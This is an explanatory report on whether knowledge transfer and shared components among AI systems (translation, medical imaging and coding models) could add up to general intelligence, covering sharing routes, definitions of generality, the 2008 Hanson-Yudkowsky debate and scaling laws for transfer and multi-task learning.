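# Knowledge transfer and shared components between AI systems as a path to general capability

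## What would it mean for separate AI systems to add up to general intelligence?

Knowledge transfer between AI systems happens when one system performs better because of something another has learned. Systems can share knowledge through training data, copied parts of a system, tools or instructions that several systems use, or messages between systems running at the same time. Some researchers expect that with enough of this sharing, a collection of narrow systems could become generally intelligent. Others think such a collection would only lengthen the list of things machines can do.

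Three systems from 2026 serve as an example. TranslateGemma translates text, and Google's translation researchers tested it on 55 language pairs (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). MedGemma 1.5, from Google Research and Google DeepMind, interprets X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and microscope slides of tissue (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The third is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, running the model Claude Opus 5.5. It writes software, runs it and fixes what fails.

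The translator could help the image reader, because medical-image models do worse outside English. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the same images and questions to five models in eight languages. Average accuracy fell from 67.73% in English to 62.23% in Arabic. A translator between an Arabic-speaking doctor and the image model might recover some of that lost accuracy, but it would need medical vocabulary. When Wang and colleagues built their test, Google Translate's drafts did not always keep medical terms precise, so the team used GPT-5.4 to correct the terminology and had medical and linguistic experts check the result. The image system's training data contains much of the vocabulary such a translator needs.

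The coding system, for its part, can build new parts for the image reader. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, gave four such systems labelled medical images, an ordinary processor and a few hours, and asked for programs that outline an organ or a tumour, a job called segmentation. On nine tasks with flat images the best programs averaged 0.602 on Dice, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far the program's outline overlaps with the correct one. nnU-Net, a specialist segmentation framework, scored 0.605. (Picking the best program for each task flatters the coding systems a little. The median run scored 0.574.)

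The coding systems could not reliably judge their own outlines. When they revised their outlines on new patients, they believed that 91% of the cases they changed had improved, but only about half had. When Cao and colleagues told them the true Dice score after each attempt, they rescued 85% of failed outlines, compared with 30% without it. A medical-image model that could grade an outline without knowing the right answer would fill that gap. The study had no such model, and graders that the coding systems trained for themselves closed none of the gap in the median case.

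### The parts of an AI system

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in ordinary software. MedGemma 1.5, for example, has about four billion weights. Training gradually adjusts a model's weights to improve its outputs.

A model is first pretrained on a broad collection of text, often with images, where it learns to predict what comes next. Developers then adapt the resulting base model to particular uses. Fine-tuning trains it further on narrower data, such as pairs of sentences in two languages. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of worked examples. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

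TranslateGemma went through both kinds of further training. Google's team started from Gemma 3, a general-purpose open model, and fine-tuned it on translations. They mixed in 30% general instruction data so that the model wouldn't overfit to translation and lose its ability to follow other instructions. They then used reinforcement learning, with several automatic graders of translation quality. MedGemma 1.5 also starts from Gemma 3, so two of the three systems in the example share a starting model even before anyone connects them.

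An agent is a model that runs a command, gets the result and uses it to choose the next command. It needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and memory and runs its commands. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses. Cao and colleagues ran two models in each, so every score they report is for a model and a harness together.

In this report, a specialist is a model or system built or tuned for one domain. A component is any part that more than one AI system can use, whether weights, a tool, a file of instructions, a stored memory or another agent.

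### Four routes from one system to another

Joint training is the most thorough kind of sharing. Developers train one model on several tasks at once, and because the tasks use the same weights, learning one can improve performance on the others (positive transfer) or worsen it (negative transfer). MedGemma 1.5, for example, was trained with a single set of weights on chest X-rays, CT, MRI, tissue slides, skin photographs and laboratory reports. Joint training is an unusual form of exchange because it produces one model rather than separate systems.

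Developers can also move weights or outputs between existing models. The simplest way is to copy the weights and keep training, as with both Gemma descendants. Model merging does arithmetic on the weights of several trained models. *MoCo* (2026), a collection of methods for combining models, includes a recipe that starts from the best model, adds the others to a running average one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the score on a development set goes up.

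Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. For much of TranslateGemma's training data, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google system, produced 128 candidate translations of each passage and an automatic grader kept the best, for up to 10,000 examples per language pair. This transferred none of Gemini's weights. The MedGemma team used a more direct form of distillation. They trained extra teacher models on CT scans, MRI scans and tissue slides, and the student model learned to match the probabilities its teachers gave to each possible next piece of text.

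AI systems can share tools and written instructions without any change to the models. A coding agent that loads MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, benefits from years of other people's work, and so does a competitor's agent that loads it. Skill files work similarly. They are reusable packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for tasks that require them.

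Last, agents can work together at run time. An orchestrator, the program or model that divides up a task, might send an Arabic question to the translator, the English version to the image reader, and the answer back to the translator. Unless somebody stores the exchange, nothing from it remains for later tasks to build on.

*When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a different classification, based on how much access to a model each method needs. Choosing which model should answer a question, or passing text between models, requires only the ability to call them. That is probably why so much research has focused on passing text, though one model's errors then flow into the next. Combining the models' probabilities for the next word requires access to those probabilities, and combining weights requires access to the weights. The scheme covers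 only models combining with models, so it leaves out toolboxes and instruction files. It does bring out an awkward case, in which two models with the same vocabulary write a sentence jointly by averaging their probabilities at each word. Neither model changes, so this is cooperation at run time, even though it combines the models at a deeper level than exchanging text.

Access also decides who can use a route. Anyone can pass text to a closed commercial model. Only its owner can merge its weights.

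### Three claims, and what would support each

It is easy to slide from "these systems share parts" to "these systems are becoming generally intelligent". There are three separate claims along the way, each stronger than the one before:

1. Reuse saves work. A system gets a better result, or the same result more cheaply, with the shared component than without it.
2. Reuse accumulates. The gains keep coming as people add components.
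3. The accumulated whole is general. It performs well on tasks for which nobody made a component.

Showing that reuse saves work requires comparing the same model on the same task, with the same amount of time, with and without the shared part. The segmentation study by Cao and colleagues comes close. They first limited the agents to classical image-processing methods, then let them use MONAI and PyTorch, a general library for neural networks. Dice scores on 2D images rose by 0.113 on average, and all 22 matched comparisons improved. For one agent on six tasks, they then added MedSAM and MedSAM2, which are pretrained specialist segmentation models, and the score rose by another 0.005. The general-purpose libraries seem to have helped much more than the specialist models. But the agents with the libraries also had eight hours to work instead of four, so some of the 0.113 may come from the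 extra time, and six runs are too few to distinguish a gain of 0.005 from no gain.

Many published comparisons don't measure how much a model gains from reusing another model's weights. For example, the largest TranslateGemma has an average error score of 3.09, against 4.04 for the unmodified Gemma 3 of the same size. The difference measures the effect of TranslateGemma's extra training. Measuring the effect of starting from Gemma 3's weights would require another model, trained from scratch on the same translations.

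Testing whether capabilities accumulate requires repeating the comparison as components are added, to see whether the gains hold, shrink or turn negative. In the segmentation study's very short series, the gain shrank from 0.113 to 0.005. On three-dimensional scans, even the libraries did not help. The best neural networks averaged 0.664 against 0.685 for the best classical programs, a shortfall the researchers attributed to the limits of an ordinary processor. Additions can also lower performance. MedGemma 1.5 gained several new abilities over its predecessor, but its score on SlakeVQA, a set of questions about medical images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8. Some of that drop may be due to the prompts, which the team changed between versions and found sometimes affected scores significantly.

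The claim that the whole is general needs the hardest test, because it requires tasks that no component covers. TranslateGemma is a small example. Neither stage of its extra training included images, yet the largest model's error score for translating text in 264 pictures fell from 2.03 to 1.58. Gemma 3 could already read images, and the extra training improved its translation. Combining these separately learned abilities, which is called composition, improved performance on a task that the extra training had not covered. Even here, the benefit was inconsistent, with almost no gain for the smallest model and a loss on one of two measures for the middle one. Translating text in a picture is also close to both original abilities.

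The coding agents look like a better candidate, since nobody built them to segment medical images. Eight of the 13 tasks in the study used data sets released after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. On the flat-image tasks among those eight, the median program still reached 96% of nnU-Net's score. The models may have memorised methods, though, since their training data presumably included a great deal about how people do segmentation.

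Another problem with using this result as evidence for a collection is that whatever generality the agents showed came from one model in one harness, with hardly any help from specialists. If one member of a collection is already general, the collection will be general too, so its generality doesn't show whether the parts added up.

### Two meanings of "general"

Most definitions of a general system go by breadth of performance, meaning how many kinds of task the system does and how well. Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 set the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard because human cognition is not general either. Morris and colleagues in 2023 distinguished only narrow from general systems. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel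 replaced those two categories with five levels of breadth, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain.

The other definition is based on learning. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it used and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones. Skill alone counts for little on this view. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs tests built on Chollet's definition, points out that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data, which hides how well the system generalises. Under this definition, a system shows intelligence by handling problems that neither it nor its developers anticipated.

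When one orchestrator directs the translator, the image reader and the coding agent, the two definitions give different results for the combined system. It does well on breadth because it translates, reads scans and writes software, and each added specialist raises its score. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a weakness of the breadth definition, because a large enough collection of narrow abilities can come close to satisfying it without having whatever the definition was meant to capture.

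The first MedGemma of this size could not describe a tissue slide, scoring 2.2 out of 100 for overlap with the wording of the real diagnosis. The developers then trained MedGemma 1.5 on about 336,000 slides paired with written reports, and it scored 49.4, about level with the best outside system in their comparison, at 49.8. By the breadth definition, the system has a new ability at close to the best known level. Chollet's definition gives it less credit because it needed so much training data to learn that ability. The result gives little reason to expect a score much above 2.2 on a kind of image that nobody has collected in the hundreds of thousands, and connecting MedGemma to a translator would not change that.

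The coding agent doesn't fit easily with the rest of the bundle because it can acquire a skill with no human in the loop, turning a set of labelled images into a working segmenter in an afternoon. It is harder to say how efficiently it learns. The agents needed labelled examples and performed about as well as nnU-Net, an existing machine learning system that also has to learn each task from labelled data, which leaves the comparison with people open. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces ARC Prize's test of that name, counts the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment on first contact and compares that count with a human one.

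Chollet's definition has its own weak spot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on it may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the point in both directions: a large fixed repertoire is weak evidence of adaptability, and fast learning within a narrow family of tasks is weak evidence of breadth. The technology theorist Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk from 2018, noted that people call a child intelligent because the child can learn and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems, and that the two abilities can exist apart. (He also argued that a collection of services which includes the service of developing new ones already has a kind of generality.)

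Whether a collection of AI systems counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. If general intelligence means breadth, the collection has to do well on tasks for which nobody supplied a part, regardless of how much data went into the parts it has. If it means the ability to learn, the number of skills the collection already has doesn't matter. It has to learn the next one with less data or fewer attempts than its members would need on their own.

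## Why did some expect AI systems to trade knowledge, and others doubt it?

Researchers tried to make AI systems share knowledge decades before there were pretrained models to copy. Many systems of the 1980s and early 1990s relied on a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules that people wrote in a formal language. Writing one was slow, and a team building a second system usually started from scratch, even in the same field. Two projects tried to end this duplication, and one of them, Cyc, later became a test case in a dispute about whether AI systems would ever trade what they had learned.

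### Knowledge written by hand

Douglas Lenat turned to Cyc after building Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb and could revise some of its own. Eurisko improved itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, and that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system had enough to learn by reading and asking questions.

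Cyc stores the fact that Bob works as an engineer as an entry linking "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". An inference engine, a program that applies rules of logic, chains such entries into proofs. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described the goal of Cyc as a shared resource that many programs could draw on. Thirty years later its owner claimed that Cyc had 25 million axioms, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that checks old predictions about AI.

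DARPA, the US military's research agency, and three other bodies funded the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which aimed to create many separate stores of knowledge that would fit together. Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991), in *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing*, described three ways to reuse work. Developers could explain a technique so that others could rebuild it, copy part of one system's knowledge into another, or let one system call another while both were running. Copying knowledge resembles today's reuse of model weights, and having one system call another resembles cooperation between agents.

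Four working groups each took on one obstacle to sharing knowledge. Systems stored knowledge in different formal languages, so one group designed an intermediate language, with a translator into it and another out of it for each existing language. Ten languages would then need 20 translators, instead of the 90 needed to translate directly between every pair. Another group tried to remove arbitrary differences between dialects of the same language. A third planned conventions for one system to query another, including a language called KQML, which would serve knowledge bases as SQL serves ordinary databases.

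The remaining obstacle was vocabulary. One knowledge base might divide objects into physical and abstract, and another into decomposable objects, nondecomposable objects, conscious beings and non-conscious things. Translating the syntax doesn't reconcile those schemes. The fourth group therefore worked on shared ontologies, which are agreed sets of terms with rules for combining them. At a Stanford summer project, several collaborators found they had all modelled mechanical devices as modules, ports and connections, but with slightly different names and in different formalisms.

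Neches and colleagues expected general knowledge, such as a model of time or causality, to be the easiest to share. They thought specialized knowledge, such as how to test chips in one factory, would be useful only to a system that had already accepted the more general knowledge underlying it.

The work led to some demonstrations, and *SHADE*, a report on an engineering project from the same community, singles out a 1993 system called PACT as the landmark. Thomas Gruber, one of Neches's co-authors, later wrote that the layers they described "survived somewhat scathed" in the Semantic Web, a set of standards for publishing facts that machines can read.

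Their broader forecast has held up better than their method. They expected developers to stop building knowledge bases from scratch and spend most of their effort on what was new to the task. The Google team that fine-tuned Gemma 3 into TranslateGemma worked roughly this way, without first having to agree on an ontology.

### The 2008 dispute

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI might become powerful. They debated again in person in June 2011. The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everything else behind. Sharing mattered because a whole economy of AI systems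 would advance together if they traded what they learned, whereas the gains from each improvement would build up inside one system if they couldn't.

Yudkowsky's argument started from the AI research of 2008. A programmer could get databases of chess games as examples, but nobody sold what an earlier program had learned from them in a form that a new program could use. He blamed the variety of designs. The projects he saw at conferences on general AI had so little in common that just setting up a language in which two of them could exchange facts would take an immense amount of work.

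He thought even identical programs would have trouble trading knowledge. If two copies of the same program each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". They could start a common vocabulary by looking at the same apple together and matching the concepts it brought to mind, but only with a language designed for the purpose. Programs with different designs would have more trouble.

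It would therefore be easier to give a new program the examples and let it relearn everything, especially as computing got cheaper. Yudkowsky also expected sharing to get harder before it got easier as systems grew more sophisticated. He thought the same barriers would keep improvements to a program's code from spreading, except between systems of the same lineage that were designed to trade with each other.

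He also didn't expect a population of specialist AIs that could do everything a person can, but only by combining their abilities. In his account, a human skill is the end product of many parts of the brain passing information to one another. He compared an AI that matched people at biology research and could do nothing else to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He did accept that a chess program could win in its own narrow, inhuman way.

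Hanson replied on 6 December 2008 that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms, then converge as people learn what works and popular designs gain from being popular. Early cars, for example, included steam-powered ones. He said Yudkowsky had been looking at visionaries, who take incompatible approaches, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share code.

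Hanson also thought that a system's capability comes mostly from its content, meaning its many small, separable features, rather than its overall architecture. Cells, ecosystems and developed economies all depend on much accumulated detail, and he expected the same of minds. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right mathematical design would be enough for human-level intelligence. He therefore expected groups that pooled their content to beat loners who started from scratch.

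Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby counts as learning from raw data. Hanson answered that a baby does get raw data but is born with a lot of guidance about which patterns to look for, and adults then direct its attention and tell it things. He argued that an AI would likewise have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about Cyc, Lenat's knowledge base. Hanson said that no other source came near its size and integration, and that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as before. Cyc might still count and check simple logic, but he thought the rest of its apparent knowledge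 lay in the English labels. Hanson objected that people would fail this test too, because nobody could hold a conversation if every word they spoke or heard became a random string.

### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that the leading AI systems of 2023 did not need its contents. Cyc still had customers, though, and its conclusions were easier to audit than a neural network's. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind or in the wrong format. People are again writing knowledge by hand for AI systems, in skill files, but they write it in ordinary language, which the models have already learned to read.

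Hanson's view on standards held up better. By 2023 AI developers had largely settled on neural networks, and mostly on one design, the transformer. A real improvement to the transformer would help with speech, text and images, so advances in method spread between projects too. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this point in 2011, when he acknowledged that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques.

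It is harder to say who was right about trading learned content. According to the 2023 post, Hanson was clearly right. Developers were routinely building on the internal encodings of BERT, an early language model, and of models trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They could also adapt a language model to handle images, or average the weights of two fine-tuned image generators and get a sensible mixture. The practice has continued since then. TranslateGemma and MedGemma 1.5 were both built from Gemma 3, which is the kind of ready-made content that Yudkowsky said nobody could buy.

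Several readers of the post disagreed with its verdict. One would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch. Another doubted that two language models could easily pool their knowledge if each had learned a fact missing from the other's training data. Averaging models' weights was also disputed. It worked on language models as well as image generators, but only if the models had the same starting weights and shared an early stretch of training, which would rule out most pairs of large language models.

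The readers had a point, because much of the sharing that works, such as that between Gemma 3 and its two descendants, falls under Yudkowsky's own exception for systems of one lineage. TranslateGemma's distillation from Gemini 2.5 Flash is also close to his prediction that a new system would take examples and do the learning again. But Gemini produced those examples, so they carried some of what it had learned, whereas a database of human chess games contains nothing that an earlier chess program learned. His explanation has also weakened, since researchers have found that separately trained models often form similar internal representations.

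Hanson seems to have been right that AI needed the content, but his worst mistake was about where it would come from. Today's models picked up their knowledge from text during pretraining; nobody entered it fact by fact. This is much closer to what he had called fantasy than to Cyc. In his defence, text isn't raw in the way that camera footage is. People wrote it, and it contains a large part of the human heritage that he said an AI would need.

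Yudkowsky did not foresee this either. The day after Hanson's reply, he published a list of ways people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He also guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind roughly as capable as a human one. According to the 2023 post, the computing power used for machine learning doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and that growth was nearly always central to the improvement in performance.

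Yudkowsky and Hanson continued to disagree about how much accumulated human knowledge matters. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that an AI could do without such knowledge. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much knowledge. Go is also a closed game that a program can practise against itself. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information, needed human games to get started, and GPT-4 learned from a large share of human writing. TranslateGemma's training combined human-written text with reinforcement learning.

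The recent examples of specialist systems fit Yudkowsky's view fairly well, because Google made both its translator and its medical model from a general one. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky also argued that GPT-3 generalised further, from a simpler design, than even he had told Hanson to expect. According to the 2023 post, a search of the debate found no prediction that definite. Hanson's picture of many specialised systems that improve as an economy resembles Drexler's model of AI as a growing collection of services, and the success of general models does not rule it out.

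In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson kept his economic conclusion but did not return to Cyc or to how AI systems exchange content. He argued that for one AI project to overtake the rest of the world, it would have to keep its key innovation from every other project while it grew, and that past innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* covers a later debate, which its host intended as a sequel to the one in 2008. The host thought Yudkowsky had given up on debating Hanson again.

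Hanson's case depends on small gains adding up. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes most innovation as "lots of little things", with a few bigger ones. Pretrained models make it plausible that reuse saves work, but they are weaker evidence that the gains accumulate. A developer who trains a new base model from scratch can keep the old one's data, code and methods, but discards its weights. Copying weights also moves knowledge only from the original model to the copy. For example, what MedGemma 1.5 learned about tissue slides stays in MedGemma unless somebody merges it with another model or trains one on its outputs.

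## When does learning one task help with another?

When tasks share weights, learning one can help or harm the others. A single training step already shows how either can happen.

### One step of training

A model's loss on a task is a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training therefore moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A step of size h that follows task A's gradient also changes the loss on task B, by approximately

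change in B's loss ≈ −h × (A's gradient · B's gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights and task A's gradient is (1, 2). If task B's gradient is (2, −0.5), the dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1, and a gradient descent step on task A with step size 0.01 lowers B's loss by about 0.01. If B's gradient is (−2, 0.5), the dot product is −1 and the same step raises B's loss by about 0.01. In the first case, the tasks still conflict over the second weight, because lowering it reduces A's loss but raises B's. B's loss falls overall because the change in the first weight lowers it by about 0.02, while the change in the second raises it by only about 0.01.

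The dot product is the same in either order, so this rule predicts that two tasks help each other equally, but measured transfer is often unequal. The rule describes one very small step, whereas real training takes many larger steps, and the gradients change along the way.

The rule seems to fail in a study of metal alloys. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained small networks to predict electrical resistivity, hardness, and whether an alloy can form a glass. The tasks' gradients were 66 to 75 degrees apart. Any angle under 90 degrees gives a positive dot product, so each task should have helped the others. But in a joint network that also learned how strongly to link the tasks, R² (the share of the variation that the predictions explain) fell from 0.897 to 0.844 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.694 for hardness. Only the glass-forming task improved,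 with the joint network identifying 72% of the glass-forming alloys, compared with 62% for a separate network.

Kang blames the different kinds of formula that relate resistivity and hardness to an alloy's composition, and the imbalance in the data set, which had 52,388 resistivity measurements but only 800 for hardness. A training batch of 32 alloys therefore held less than one hardness measurement on average. The joint loss weighted hardness 65 times as heavily to compensate, which probably made the training steps erratic. Kang also tried PCGrad, a method that removes the part of one task's gradient that points against another's. The hardness score then reached 0.855, better than the separate network's. PCGrad acts only when gradients conflict, so they probably did in some steps, regardless of the reported angles.

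### Competing for capacity

Gradients don't show whether one set of weights has room for both tasks. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, treats this as a question about information. All the tasks draw on a shared representation, the model's internal summary of its input, and that summary can hold only so much. Khan proves that

information about all the tasks' answers, added up ≤ capacity + redundancy

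Redundancy is the overlap between the tasks' answers. It equals the sum of the information in each task's answers minus the information in all the answers together.

Suppose two tasks each require reporting the result of a coin flip, and the representation holds one bit. If both tasks concern the same flip, that bit is enough for both, so one bit of capacity and one bit of redundancy give two bits of useful information in total. If the tasks concern two different coins, there is no redundancy, and the bit can store only one of the results. Capacity therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of unrelated tasks.

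A representation can also waste its capacity. If the bit records only whether two separate coins match, it helps with neither task on its own, though anyone who also knew one coin's result could work out the other. Khan measures interference by this kind of leftover dependence between the answers.

The sharing rule compares one representation for all tasks with separate representations for groups of tasks, at the same total capacity. Splitting is better if and only if it removes more interference than it loses in redundancy between the groups. The rule assumes that each representation depends only on the input and uses its capacity optimally. It also ignores information that the answers give only in combination.

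Capacity also has to be scarce, which matters in practice. With two bits available for two reports of the same coin, separate representations lose nothing, yet the formula still gives them a one-bit loss for the redundancy they gave up. The formula is exact only if the separate representations together carry as much information about the answers as the shared one did.

Khan also connects redundancy to gradients. In a simple linear model, under some conditions on noise and signal strength, the tasks with the most similar gradients at the start of training also have the most correlated answers. Developers could therefore group tasks by their gradients.

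Khan tested this by adding adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to a frozen copy of BERT. For twelve emotion labels, one shared adapter scored 0.708, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate adapters for groups of similar labels, with the same total size, scored 0.821. On eight more varied language tasks, grouping raised the average score only from 0.712 to 0.723. Lack of capacity can't explain the whole advantage of grouping, because the shared emotion adapter's score fell from 0.744 to 0.682 when Khan made it eight times larger. Extra capacity shouldn't lower the score, so training problems probably also hurt the shared adapter.

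### How much data pretraining is worth

Fine-tuning differs from joint training in that the model learns the source task first, usually from far more data. Researchers at OpenAI measured the benefit in 2021, on models that are now history. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on the programming language Python, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. They found that

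D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, meaning the extra Python, in characters, that the Python-only model would need to do equally well.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For transfer from text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

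For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the law gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining is then worth about 470 times as much Python as the developer has. (The curves that Hernandez and colleagues measured put this case nearer 1,000 times, so the fitted law is only a rough guide.)

With ten times as much Python, D_T rises only by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so pretraining is then worth about 72 times the Python in hand. The proportional gain is largest when target data are scarce, because the amount transferred hardly depends on how much target data there is.

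The choice of pretraining data matters too. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the same example, the law then gives about 545 million characters, nearly four times as much as with pretraining on text alone. With either kind of pretraining data, a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much.

The law holds only when data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues defined as at most a tenth of what the model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. When Python data were plentiful, pretraining could hurt performance. The smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. The researchers called this ossification, suggesting that pretraining had made the weights too hard to change.

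Their law also treats the amount of pretraining data as fixed. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds this amount to the equation and defines a "transfer gap", the most that unlimited pretraining could contribute. When the pretraining data is very different from the target data, this maximum may be low, and then only more target data will help.

Later work on languages found a similar crossover in larger models. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights. For a single language, starting from an existing multilingual model worked better than training from scratch when the further training used fewer than 144 billion tokens (pieces of words). Models trained from scratch overtook the adapted ones somewhere between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

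Longpre and colleagues also used a law in which a model's effective data for a language such as Swahili is its Swahili text plus a fraction of its text in every other language, with a discount for text that the model sees repeatedly. When the fraction was the same for all other languages, the law explained 66% of the variation in loss on language mixtures left out of the fit. Using separate fractions for the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target raised this to 82%, so the choice of source languages matters as well as the amount of text.

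Data from other tasks can help in two ways. It may speed up learning, as more data from the target task would, or change the best performance the model could reach. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026) estimate these two effects separately in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*. Their tasks were to predict how drug compounds act on 244 proteins, with about 90% of the answers missing. They found that adjusting the gradients and sorting the tasks into groups both worked poorly.

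### Which tasks help which

Researchers can't easily predict which tasks will help each other, so several teams have trained models on many combinations and compared the results. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) did this early on in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, using networks thousands of times smaller than today's. They chose five vision tasks, including segmentation, finding edges, finding distinctive points (keypoints) and determining which way each surface faces (surface normals). For every pair, they compared one network trained on both tasks with two single-task networks that each took half as much compute to run.

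| Task measured | Trained together with | Small network (4 million weights) | Large network (16.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints | Surface normals | +1.37% | +88.98% |
| Surface normals | Keypoints | −0.02% | −10.12% |
| Edges | Segmentation | −34.64% | +27.80% |
| Segmentation | Edges | +3.07% | +0.03% |

Training the large network on surface normals and keypoints together nearly doubled its performance on keypoints but worsened its performance on surface normals. Adding segmentation harmed edge detection in the small network but helped it in the large one. Across all 20 one-way effects, the correlation between the two networks was only 0.08, so the effects in one were almost no help in predicting the effects in the other. Neither set of effects matched earlier measurements of how well each task worked as a starting point for fine-tuning on another.

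Standley and colleagues also cut the training images from 3.9 million to 200,000. The average gain from joint training in the large network fell from 13.5% to 2.6%, although joint training might have been expected to help more with so little data. This result is compatible with the 2021 scaling law, because the models pretrained on text had plenty of source data, while in this experiment every task was short of images.

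A more recent map covers 13 visual tasks and much larger models. In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, on one task at a time and tested each on the other tasks without further training. They divided each change in accuracy by the original gap to perfect accuracy, so a rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.5 and a fall from 80% to 70% scores −0.5. A fall from 98% to 97% also scores −0.5, which makes small losses on nearly solved tasks look severe.

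Training on basic perception, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera, helped other tasks most on average. The effects were again lopsided. For example, models tended to get worse at spotting AI-generated images when trained on other tasks. Measuring these effects can help in choosing training data. For two tasks, training the middle-sized model on data from the tasks that had helped most worked better than training it on the target task itself, though Sachdeva and colleagues call that result preliminary.

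Longpre and colleagues studied transfer between 38 languages in models with 2 billion weights, measuring 80 pairs directly and estimating the rest. They trained each bilingual model on equal amounts of two languages and measured how much training it needed to match a model trained on only one. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor harmed, and a negative score means it harmed. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so languages interfered with each other on average, but less when they shared a script.

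English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Spanish and French helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian. Over all pairs, however, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (the correlation was −0.11), which a single dot product can't explain because it is the same in both directions.

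### What it costs to add more languages

Languages are a convenient test of whether the gains accumulate, because researchers can keep adding them to one model. As they add more, performance in each language often falls, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality.

Using a fitted law, Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model can cover four times as many languages, without getting worse at any of them, if it has only 1.4 times as many weights and trains on 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, so learning one language helps with others.

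On these figures, joint training saves nearly a third of the text but only about 4% of the computation. Training computation grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text, so it rises by a factor of 3.84, compared with 4 for training four separate models that each cover the original number of languages. The joint model is also far smaller than the four separate models combined, but it needs more computation to process each piece of text than any one of them.

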